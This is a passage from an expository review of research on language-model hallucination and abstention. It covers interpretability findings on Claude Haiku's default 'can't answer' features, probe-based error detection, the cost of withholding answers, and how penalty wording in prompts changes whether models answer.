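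In the chat about Batkin, features related to sport push Haiku towards naming a sport. A second group, which the team labelled "can't answer", has a stronger effect and pushes it towards an apology. Features that are active in all kinds of chats turn on the "can't answer" group, so declining appears to be the default. "Unknown name" features strengthen the group further, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

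Haiku can answer that Michael Jordan played basketball because features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the default "can't answer" group. On this account, Haiku declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about him suppresses that group, so it doesn't need to detect that he is unknown.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

This arrangement can fail when Haiku recognises a name but lacks the fact. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. In the Karpathy chat, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan chat were active, though more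 weakly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary, calls this a "misfire".

The team changed these features and recorded what Haiku did:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
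| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Declines, if the change is large enough |

Most of the changes altered Haiku's replies, so the features affect its decision. But the third row did not fit the team's hypothesis, and most changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The Karpathy error shows that a hallucination can arise in this way, but one example cannot establish how often this happens.

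Models may hallucinate partly because they decide too early whether to decline. Haiku's apologies start with the first word of the reply, so it has largely made that choice before it writes a title. At that point it can use its familiarity with Karpathy, but any sign of doubt that depends on the title comes too late to affect the decision. In Orgad and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B, probes predicted errors better at the answer than at the end of the question.

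The ability to recognise names seems to come from pretraining. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) used a related method to split a base model's activations into interpretable directions, some of which indicated whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Changing the activations along these directions could make the chat version of the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Because the directions came from the base model, chat fine-tuning seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. This is further evidence that "I do not know" has some internal correlate in a transformer.

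The directions also disrupted later parts of the network that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. The recognition signal may therefore affect whether the model retrieves a fact, as well as whether it tries to answer.

### Familiarity without knowledge

A larger experiment suggests that Haiku's mistake about Karpathy was not specific to one prompt. Psychologists call a person's sense that they could recall something a "feeling of knowing". *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a counterpart in language models by asking the model, before it answers, "Can you answer this question correctly?" The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

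They trained Qwen2.5-7B to make this judgment, then placed short pieces of text before 1,460 trivia questions. They removed any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Correct sentences on the subject | 0.68 | 51% |
| Incorrect sentences on the subject | 0.77 | 40% |

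Unrelated words made the model much less likely to say it could answer, although its accuracy did not fall. Incorrect sentences on the right subject increased that likelihood more than correct ones did, even though the incorrect sentences did not help it answer. The model was therefore responding partly to the amount of relevant-looking material, whether or not it was true.

Fu and colleagues also found higher scores when the model repeated the same mistake. On 1,149 questions where all 16 sampled answers were wrong, the average score was 0.41 when the answers varied most and 0.81 when nearly all of them agreed. A model that keeps producing the same wrong answer is therefore likely to judge that it knows the answer.

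The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in 1993 that people judge whether they know something from clues that come to mind, without inspecting the memory itself. The Qwen results resemble this, though Fu and colleagues don't claim the underlying process is the same. They ran these tests only on a model trained to make the judgment, so the training may have created some of the model's sensitivity to irrelevant clues.

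### Does confidence control abstention?

Familiarity with a name is different from confidence in a particular answer. Kumaran and colleagues, discussed earlier, tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer or abstain. In their fit, GPT-4o was equally likely to do either when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it.

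Confidence could predict whether a model abstains without causing the decision, so the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They took 50 multiple-choice questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it was allowed to abstain. On 25 of them, Gemma had given its answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and on the other 25 the gap was small. Subtracting the second group's average activations from the first group's gave a "high-confidence" direction. The researchers then added this direction to Gemma's activations on 500 new questions, or subtracted it.

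Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions with its activations unchanged. The strongest shift towards confidence cut this rate to 7.0%, and the strongest shift away from confidence raised it to 66.5%. Something in the activations therefore has a large effect on abstention.

It is less clear that the direction represents confidence in being right, because it came from the gap between answering and abstaining and may partly represent a preference for the abstain option. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in policy. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so whether it abstained depended directly on the gap that this measure tracks. The analysis therefore cannot separate a loss of confidence from a stronger preference for abstaining.

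Gemma's accuracy also casts doubt on how well its confidence tracks correctness. On the questions it attempted, it was right 53.7% of the time under the strongest push towards confidence and 59.2% under the strongest push away. Going from the first condition to the second removed about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions. If Gemma's confidence had tracked correctness well, the push away should have removed mostly wrong answers first. Instead, the result is close to that of Model B, which declined at random.

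A probe on the activations just before Gemma's answer also predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. Gemma's output confidence scored 0.62 in the same analysis but 0.81 on a separate set of calibration questions, so it is unclear how much of Gemma's poor selection was due to a weak signal.

Another result points more clearly to the readout. The team showed each of four models its own answer and asked it to choose a description of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the output probabilities did, but they helped predict when the models would abstain, even after the team controlled for the output probabilities. The decision to abstain therefore seems to combine a better signal with a worse one, which could help explain why GPT-4o gained so little accuracy by abstaining.

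### Confident enough to answer

In the last part of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so the most likely option always had at least a 25% chance of being right, and a model that followed the rule would have answered every question at that threshold.

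The fitted curve implies that at the 10% threshold GPT-4o still needed about 60% confidence before it was as likely to answer as to abstain. This is excessive caution, the opposite of the guessing that the incentives explanation predicts. The prompt may have encouraged this caution by describing abstention as asking an "oracle LLM" for advice and mentioning no penalty for doing so.

Gemma, by contrast, abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions with the same prompt until the threshold reached 80%. The team generated 20 rewordings and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. So a model's cutoff depends heavily on how the prompt describes abstention, even when the stated threshold is the same.

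Kumaran and colleagues also left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when allowed to. Their finding that confidence guides abstention therefore covers only models that abstain fairly often. It may not hold for models that almost always answer, which are the ones most likely to guess.

### Learning facts without updating the judgment

Training could change a model's judgment of whether it can answer a question without changing its recall of the fact, if the two are separate processes. To find where the judgment arises, Fu and colleagues corrupted the subject of a question, which disturbed the model's "yes" or "no" about whether it could answer. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brought the judgment back. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoration had the largest effect about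 two-thirds of the way through the layers. An earlier study of GPT models had placed factual recall about one-third of the way through.

This order fits a model that retrieves first and judges afterwards. But the two studies used different models. Late layers also prepare the wording of a reply, so the peak may partly reflect the choice between "yes" and "no". Fu and colleagues also saw the late signal when the judgment was wrong.

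They then fine-tuned seven models on trivia answers and used other trivia questions to measure accuracy and the AUROC of the judgment. Finally, they trained the models on the judgment itself, using examples labelled by whether the model could answer correctly.

| Model | Accuracy before → after fact training | AUROC before | AUROC after fact training | AUROC after both kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
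| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Fact training raised accuracy in all seven models but lowered AUROC in six. The drop was large only in Qwen2.5-3B, whose judgment went from useful to barely better than chance. The two smallest models had almost no ability to discriminate before training, and some of the other differences are small enough to be noise. In a second set of runs, AUROC again fell to 0.519 in Qwen2.5-3B and dropped from 0.735 to 0.592 in Qwen2.5-7B, while it again rose slightly in the 14-billion-parameter model. The loss therefore seems real in some mid-sized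 models and minor in the largest ones.

Training only the judgment, without training on facts, also raised AUROC in all seven models. In every model except the smallest, it changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points. These models could therefore learn to judge their answers better without learning many more facts. As with Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), though, some of the improvement may come from learning which questions are hard for any model.

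Judgment training didn't help two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, which stayed at an AUROC of 0.500. Fu and colleagues suggest that correctness labels were not enough to bring out a useful signal in these models. But a model that gives every question the same score also has an AUROC of exactly 0.500, so the training itself may have failed.

A model's trained judgment of which questions it can answer can also become outdated. Fu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B three successive batches of facts. When they trained the judgment after the first batch and then froze it, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 by the third batch. Among questions the model got wrong, the share it had judged answerable rose from 46% to 75%. When they retrained the judgment after each batch, its AUROC stayed at about 0.80 and that share fell to about 20%. Post-training can therefore make a model overestimate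 what it knows even if nobody rewards it for guessing.

### Where the fault lies

Post-training seems to have made declining the default in Haiku, whereas the incentives explanation holds that training leaves models inclined to guess. The same network guessed a sport when the prompt lacked chat formatting but apologised when the formatting was present. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the apology to fine-tuning against hallucination.

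That default did not prevent the Karpathy error, and the evidence doesn't settle why. Haiku's features may register that Karpathy is familiar while nothing in the network indicates that the title is doubtful, which would be missing self-knowledge. Alternatively, the network may contain a sign that the title is doubtful, perhaps in how widely Haiku spreads its probability over different titles, but that sign may not reach the "can't answer" features. This would be a readout failure.

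The error could also come from the model's policy for when to answer. The "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so if the default of declining had been harder to override, Haiku might have declined the question about Karpathy and still answered the one about Jordan. Post-training could strengthen that default.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by repeating Villuri and colleagues' comparison on thousands of factual questions, using the "known answer" features instead of the output margin. If a probe predicted Haiku's errors clearly better than those features did, that would suggest that the problem is in the readout.

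## How well can models separate what they know from what they do not?

If nothing in Haiku's network marked the Karpathy title as doubtful, neither a better readout nor a stricter policy could have singled out that error. The case for missing self-knowledge is strongest when it rests on such errors. Someone making that case can accept that models have some signal of what they know and still argue that it is usually too imprecise to be worth acting on.

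In the published results that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini only 0.68–0.72 when writing biographies. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate the two perfectly. Developers would then have to give up right answers to get rid of wrong ones, a loss the paper calls a "utility tax", and many are unwilling to accept it. On this account, weak self-knowledge is part of why developers release models that guess.

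### The price of removing an error

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to estimate how many right answers a model loses when it withholds those it is least confident in. Right answers tended to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. After rescaling, the scores were nearly perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71. The simulated model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut errors from 25% of questions to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

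Good calibration doesn't prevent this loss. The model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has to give all its answers or withhold them all. (Yona and colleagues would have it give them with a hedge.) Withholding them costs 1.5 right answers for each error removed. At 80% confidence the price is 4 right answers per error, and at confidence p it is

p / (1 − p)

With calibrated confidence, a developer can calculate how many correct answers are lost for each error avoided by withholding answers, but only better discrimination reduces that number, by moving confidence out of the middle of the range towards 0% or 100%. For answers at confidence p, the number also equals the error penalty that makes p the threshold for answering. At 80% confidence, four correct answers are lost for each error avoided, so withholding is worthwhile only if an error does more than four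 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

The model loses more correct answers as it withholds more, so the 52% figure depends heavily on the target. The last row of the table uses Yona and colleagues' result, and the two rows above it follow from the distributions they chose.

| Errors removed | Right answers lost | Right / wrong / declined per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75 / 25 / 0 |
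| A quarter | 5% | 71 / 19 / 10 |
| Half | 20% | 60 / 12 / 28 |
| Four-fifths | 52% | 36 / 5 / 59 |

Even with this weak signal, the model can avoid the first quarter of its errors while losing very few correct answers. Whether the trade-off in the last row is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. With a penalty of 1 per error, the model in that row scores 31, while answering everything would score 50. With a penalty of 3, it scores 21, while answering everything would score 0.

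The 5% target is also less strict than it sounds, because it is a share of all questions. The model in the last row answers 41 questions and gets 5 wrong, so 12% of its answers are still false. With these distributions, reducing that share to 5% would mean giving up about 97% of the right answers. A small change to the assumed distributions would change the 97% figure a lot, because it depends on the very top of the confidence range.

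### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

AUROC averages over all errors, and some are much harder to detect than others. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly. *HACK*, also by Simhi and colleagues, builds on this by classifying errors by whether the model holds the fact and how certain it is of its wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday would count as low-certainty errors made without knowledge of the fact.

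*HACK* places questions on the knowledge axis by collecting six short answers to each question from three open models with 7–9 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the models were right all six times on about two-thirds of questions and never right on about 30%. On Natural Questions, a harder set, they were always right on about a third and never right on 60–64%. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between, partly because *HACK* sampled with little randomness, which makes answers more likely to agree.

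The team then asked the known questions again with small changes to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". With prompts that resembled ordinary use, the models gave wrong answers to 4–11% of the questions they had answered correctly every time.

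The team measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from errors. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* had found 10–40%. Measured by token probability, Mistral-7B made these confident errors on roughly 1% of the trivia questions it knew and 4% of the questions it knew in the harder set.

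An imperfect signal will place some errors above any useful cutoff, so these percentages don't show that confident errors are a distinct kind. Simhi and colleagues reply that the same questions keep producing them. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The confident errors are therefore not just noise. But a wrong answer with a high probability is also more likely to be repeated when the prompt changes, so the overlap doesn't prove that confident errors have a separate cause.

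These errors are stronger evidence against output-based confidence than against self-knowledge as a whole. When Simhi and colleagues used measures of certainty to decide which answers to withhold, the measures caught most errors but missed many of the confident ones. Probes on the activations did nearly as well on confident errors as on others, and training a probe with extra examples of confident errors improved its performance by 1–5%. The activations therefore held some information about these errors that the output-based measures missed, which is consistent with a readout failure.

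### Errors that resemble recall

Confident errors on familiar subjects may be the hardest to detect. A model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer Chicago instead of Honolulu because his name often appears with Chicago. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model produces such an error in the same way as a right answer. In their view, a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

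They had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements, and it got 3,506 right. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the model produces its answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for right answers. 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were not. The table shows the AUROC for telling each kind of error from right answers.

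| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Training the model to decline produced a similar contrast. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 unassociated errors relabelled as refusals and 1,000 right answers. It then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate associated errors from right answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to such errors to only 33%.

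This is the best evidence that some errors leave little usable trace, but the sorting rule exaggerates the contrast. The rule selects errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as right answers do, so some of their resemblance to right answers comes from the selection itself. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and report finding the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the network. The probe's score of 0.69 is also well above chance.

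Associated errors made up only 16% of all errors, but they are more common for well-known subjects, which users probably ask about more often. Even in the most popular of three groups, 34% of answers were unassociated errors and 14% were associated ones. For unassociated errors, page views worked about as well as the model's own output probability. Much of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be recognition that a subject is obscure.

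Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, deliberately created misleading associations by training small models on invented biographies. They controlled the probability, ρ, that a person's surname determined attributes such as birth city. With ρ at zero, some methods detected hallucinations well. As ρ rose towards 0.9, output-based methods and probes both got much worse, and models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often. Larger models did no better than small ones.

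With ρ at 0.9, though, a guess based on a new person's surname would be right about 90% of the time if new people followed the same pattern. High confidence would then be justified, and the model would lack only a way to spot the exceptions. It would be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, like the flat model in the birthday example. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of learner, that any version that generalises well must pick up such correlations. Errors would be trivial to detect in a version that only memorised its data, but it would generalise to almost nothing. So if this result carries over to language models, they cannot generalise well without making some confident errors.

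Real models show a similar pattern on SimpleQA. Wang and colleagues used a stand-in for ρ: how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models they tested, including GPT-5, were more confident and more consistent when this overlap was high. In the group with the highest overlap, most detection methods did barely better than chance on two open models. Strong associations may account for some of the wrong GPT-5 answers that passed the consistency check, since they would produce the same wrong answer twice.

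### Do probes work on new kinds of question?

Most high AUROCs for probes come from testing them on the same kind of question they were trained on. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Between other tasks, a transferred probe did no better than output probabilities. They concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

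Later results were worse. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that every detector they examined performed close to chance on new kinds of data. The researchers traced most of one leading method's success on a standard dataset to a spurious correlation in the data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes in how a statement is presented can weaken a model's internal separation of true and false statements.

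Yona and colleagues take the transfer failures as a sign that the information is often missing from the network. But a probe can also fail because it has learned the wrong feature. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of true and false statements, from definitions to events in fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but barely beat chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the data did well in every case, so the network contained a general direction for truth that the narrower probes had missed.

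That general direction may play little part in the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along it, the model performed slightly worse, whereas directions specific to one kind of statement improved performance. The statements they used were also about well-known matters, such as the boiling point of water. Yona and colleagues' conjecture concerns a harder task, which is whether a model can detect its own errors on obscure facts.

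In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) suspected that ordinary probes learn shortcuts, such as the length of an answer, that predict correctness only in the training dataset. To remove these shortcuts, they added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not make this prediction from the answer's length or style alone.

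They trained the probes only on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA's questions are about obscure subjects. The results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, were as follows:

| AUROC | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Probe with shortcuts removed | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The ordinary probe was slightly better on familiar data and much worse on new data, as one would expect if it relied on shortcuts. The new probes also read the activations at a different position, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Across three models with 2–3 billion parameters, the new probes scored 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA. These models had a signal that carried over to new questions, but it was weakest for obscure subjects, where most hallucinations occur. The results are more consistent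 with Yona and colleagues' view that the signal is limited than with the view that no general signal exists.

### Can a transformer register its own ignorance?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer represents relations between words, not facts about the world, so it has no state of knowing or not knowing. In their account, a low probability shows only that the training text offers little precedent for a continuation. The network must always produce another word, so they treat "I don't know" as one more phrase, which the network writes when the context resembles contexts where it appeared in training. On this view, no reward can teach a model to abstain at the right moments.

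To abstain well, a model needs something that predicts whether its answer is right, and a statistical regularity can serve as well as a belief. Semantic entropy and GPT-4o's output probabilities are predictors of this kind. Training can also link the phrase "I don't know" to such a predictor. It did so when Gekhman and colleagues relabelled unknown facts with that phrase, and wrong answers fell far more than right ones.

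Ackermann and Emanuilov's experimental evidence comes from their Licensing Oracle, a program that checks a model's answers against an outside store of facts and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, every answer the program let through was correct. This is good evidence that checking against a reliable source works, at least for questions the source covers. It isn't evidence that internal signals are absent, because the program doesn't use them and would have blocked the same false answers whether the model had perfect self-knowledge or none.

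Kalai and colleagues used a similar system, with a database and a calculator, to argue that hallucination is not inevitable, so an outside checker's success is compatible with both positions. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that the unaided model kept giving false answers even when prompts or fine-tuning encouraged it to abstain. A weak signal would have the same effect, so this result doesn't show that the model had none.

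### How much error is still avoidable?

The range of 0.70–0.85 describes the methods researchers have tried so far. Yona and colleagues do not prove that it is a ceiling, and some results already exceed it. GPT-4o's output probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.90, although on questions with four answer options. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports 0.83–0.96 for simple probes on Qwen2.5-7B, but for the different task of flagging individual false words in long passages. Fu and colleagues' experiments show that training can also improve discrimination.

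Some errors must be undetectable to the model that makes them. If the training text consistently gave the wrong date for an event, a model that learned the date well would have no basis for treating it as uncertain. Nobody has measured what share of errors arise this way, and it probably varies by subject.

The AUROC also doesn't determine how many correct answers a developer must give up to remove a given share of errors, so Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off. The consistency check on SimpleQA removed 68% of GPT-5's errors and 14% of its correct answers. In the simulation, removing the same share of errors would have removed about 38% of the correct answers. The difference is partly because the check, which uses two answers, separates right from wrong better than the simulated signal does.

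Cheang and colleagues' results suggest another reason why real trade-offs may differ from the simulated one. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong and, as in their data, 16% of its errors are associated, which makes 4 associated errors and 21 others. If the model could recognise all 21, it could cut its errors to 4 without losing any right answers, but removing the last 4 would then mean losing many. Real signals are less accurate than this, since even the best probe scored 0.93 on the easier group. Still, with a mixture of this kind, a model would lose few right answers by removing most of its errors, but would find it nearly impossible to remove them all.

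Yona and colleagues use the term "honest mistakes" for errors that a model makes with genuine confidence. Developers can reduce these only by giving the model more knowledge. Many current errors are not honest mistakes, including the two-thirds of GPT-5's errors on SimpleQA that the consistency check removed.

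## Do models guess less when told that errors cost points?

GPT-5 could have avoided about two-thirds of its errors on SimpleQA by comparing its own answers. A simpler remedy would be to tell it that it loses points for errors. If models guess only because guessing raises their scores, a penalty stated in the prompt should make them decline more questions, starting with those they are most likely to get wrong. A model without self-knowledge might also decline more often, but it would withhold right and wrong answers at the same rate.

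Kalai and colleagues tested this on the four frontier models in their SimpleQA experiment. For error penalties of 1, 3 and 9, they told each model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively, and offered 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 points for abstaining. When there was no penalty, they told the model never to abstain.

### Frontier models respond, but not enough

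In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table shows their scores per 100 questions with a penalty of 1.

| | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 |

Declining at random could not have produced these gains. All four scores were already positive, and a model that drops half its answers at random halves its score. The models must have withheld more wrong answers than right ones, so they had some self-knowledge and used more of it when the prompt penalized errors.

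GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, shows the same effect in reverse. With no scoring rule in the prompt, it declined 63% of the questions, answered 16% correctly and got 21% wrong. When the prompt told it to guess because abstentions earned nothing, it declined fewer than 2%. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, but only about 6 of them (9%) were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave by default. This suggests that by default it declined questions it was less likely to get right, and it stopped doing so when told that abstentions earned nothing, as the incentives explanation predicts. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question under both prompts, so it had little room to guess more.

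At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four frontier models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. But a model that estimated its chances well could get the same score if it still answered when they fell below the threshold.

To score above zero at these penalties, a model also needs a good signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. When the prompt stated no rule, the consistency check left GPT-5 with about 42 right and 14 wrong answers per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its score would be roughly zero.

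### Penalties of up to 100 points

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used much larger penalties. Its test, RiskEval, asked ten models to answer or abstain and to state their confidence, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. For answering to score better on average than abstaining, a model needs a 91% chance of being right at a penalty of 10 and a 99% chance at a penalty of 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, so many of them test reasoning more than memory.

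As the penalty grew, the models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 or more, which is far too low to justify answering. Its choice to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence on only 26% of the questions. For the other nine models, the figure ranged from 12% to 62%. A second prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence wasn't high enough, but this made almost no difference.

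These mismatches don't depend on whether the stated confidence was accurate, so they point to the policy or the readout rather than a weak signal. This interpretation depends on the model using the number it states to make its decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than the number it reports.

The team also had a program decide when to answer, based on whether the model's stated confidence exceeded the threshold. At high penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, this improved all ten models' scores, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the confidence was useful. That evidence is weak, because all ten models still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Much of the gain also does not depend on self-knowledge. If a model reported 80% confidence in every answer, the program would withhold all of them at a penalty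 of 10, and the model would still outscore one that kept guessing.

Surprisingly, GPT-5-mini did not respond to penalties in RiskEval, though it had responded strongly to a stated rule on SimpleQA. RiskEval gave only the points, so the model had to work out the threshold itself. This difference may not matter much, since Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small test that stated penalties instead of abstention rewards. RiskEval's prompt also included the instruction "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged each model to answer regardless of the penalty.

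### Naming "I abstain" as a reply

Moon examined how much the wording matters. The main experiment tested 12 model versions, taken from three post-training stages of four open models with 3–8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). It used the same rule as Kalai and colleagues, with 1,000 questions split equally between TriviaQA and PopQA. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions the models declined, including two larger models that Moon tested separately.

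| | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Mean of 12, with the extra line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B, with the extra line | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4, with the extra line | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that followed the rule would have abstained more at the higher threshold, or at least no less.

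Abstention was already at 93% with the extra line, so it had little room to rise. But it didn't rise without the line either, when it had plenty of room. It also didn't rise by more than 3.4 points in Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and two other models, which declined to answer between 38% and 66% of the questions with the line in place.

Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With a 75% threshold, the models abstained 24% of the time when the prompt stated the rule as point penalties, 35% when it named "I don't know" as the reply and listed the points, and 10% when it told them to answer only if they were more than 75% sure. They abstained most often, 55% of the time, when the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer and gave no threshold or score. Kumaran and colleagues had similarly found that rewording a prompt could move Gemma's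 cutoff.

Moon relates this to *I-CALM* (2026), in which Zong, Li and colleagues found that rewarding abstention affected models' choices far more than penalizing errors did. The threshold in Kalai and colleagues' rule is also a reward for abstaining, yet raising it barely changed the behavior of Moon's models. Moon suggests that both results make sense if models respond to whether abstaining is rewarded but mostly ignore the size of the reward.

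### An option called "Cerulean"

If prompt wording can make a model decline to answer, some abstentions may be poor evidence of what the model knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models on logic problems in which each conclusion was definitely true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option led the models to choose it 34.5% of the time and lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would pick "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

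Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions the models had declined. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The team concludes that the prompt, rather than an inability to answer, caused the abstentions.

Some of those right answers must have been lucky, though. If the models solved some of the declined problems and guessed the rest with a 50% chance of being right, they would need to solve only about a third to score 66%. The models also abstained selectively. They got 79% of all the problems right before the change, and about 91% of those they attempted when "Unknown" was available. The extra option therefore seems to have made the models too cautious without making them decline at random. An answer with a 66% chance of being right is worth giving unless an error loses about 2 points or more, and these prompts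 stated no penalty.

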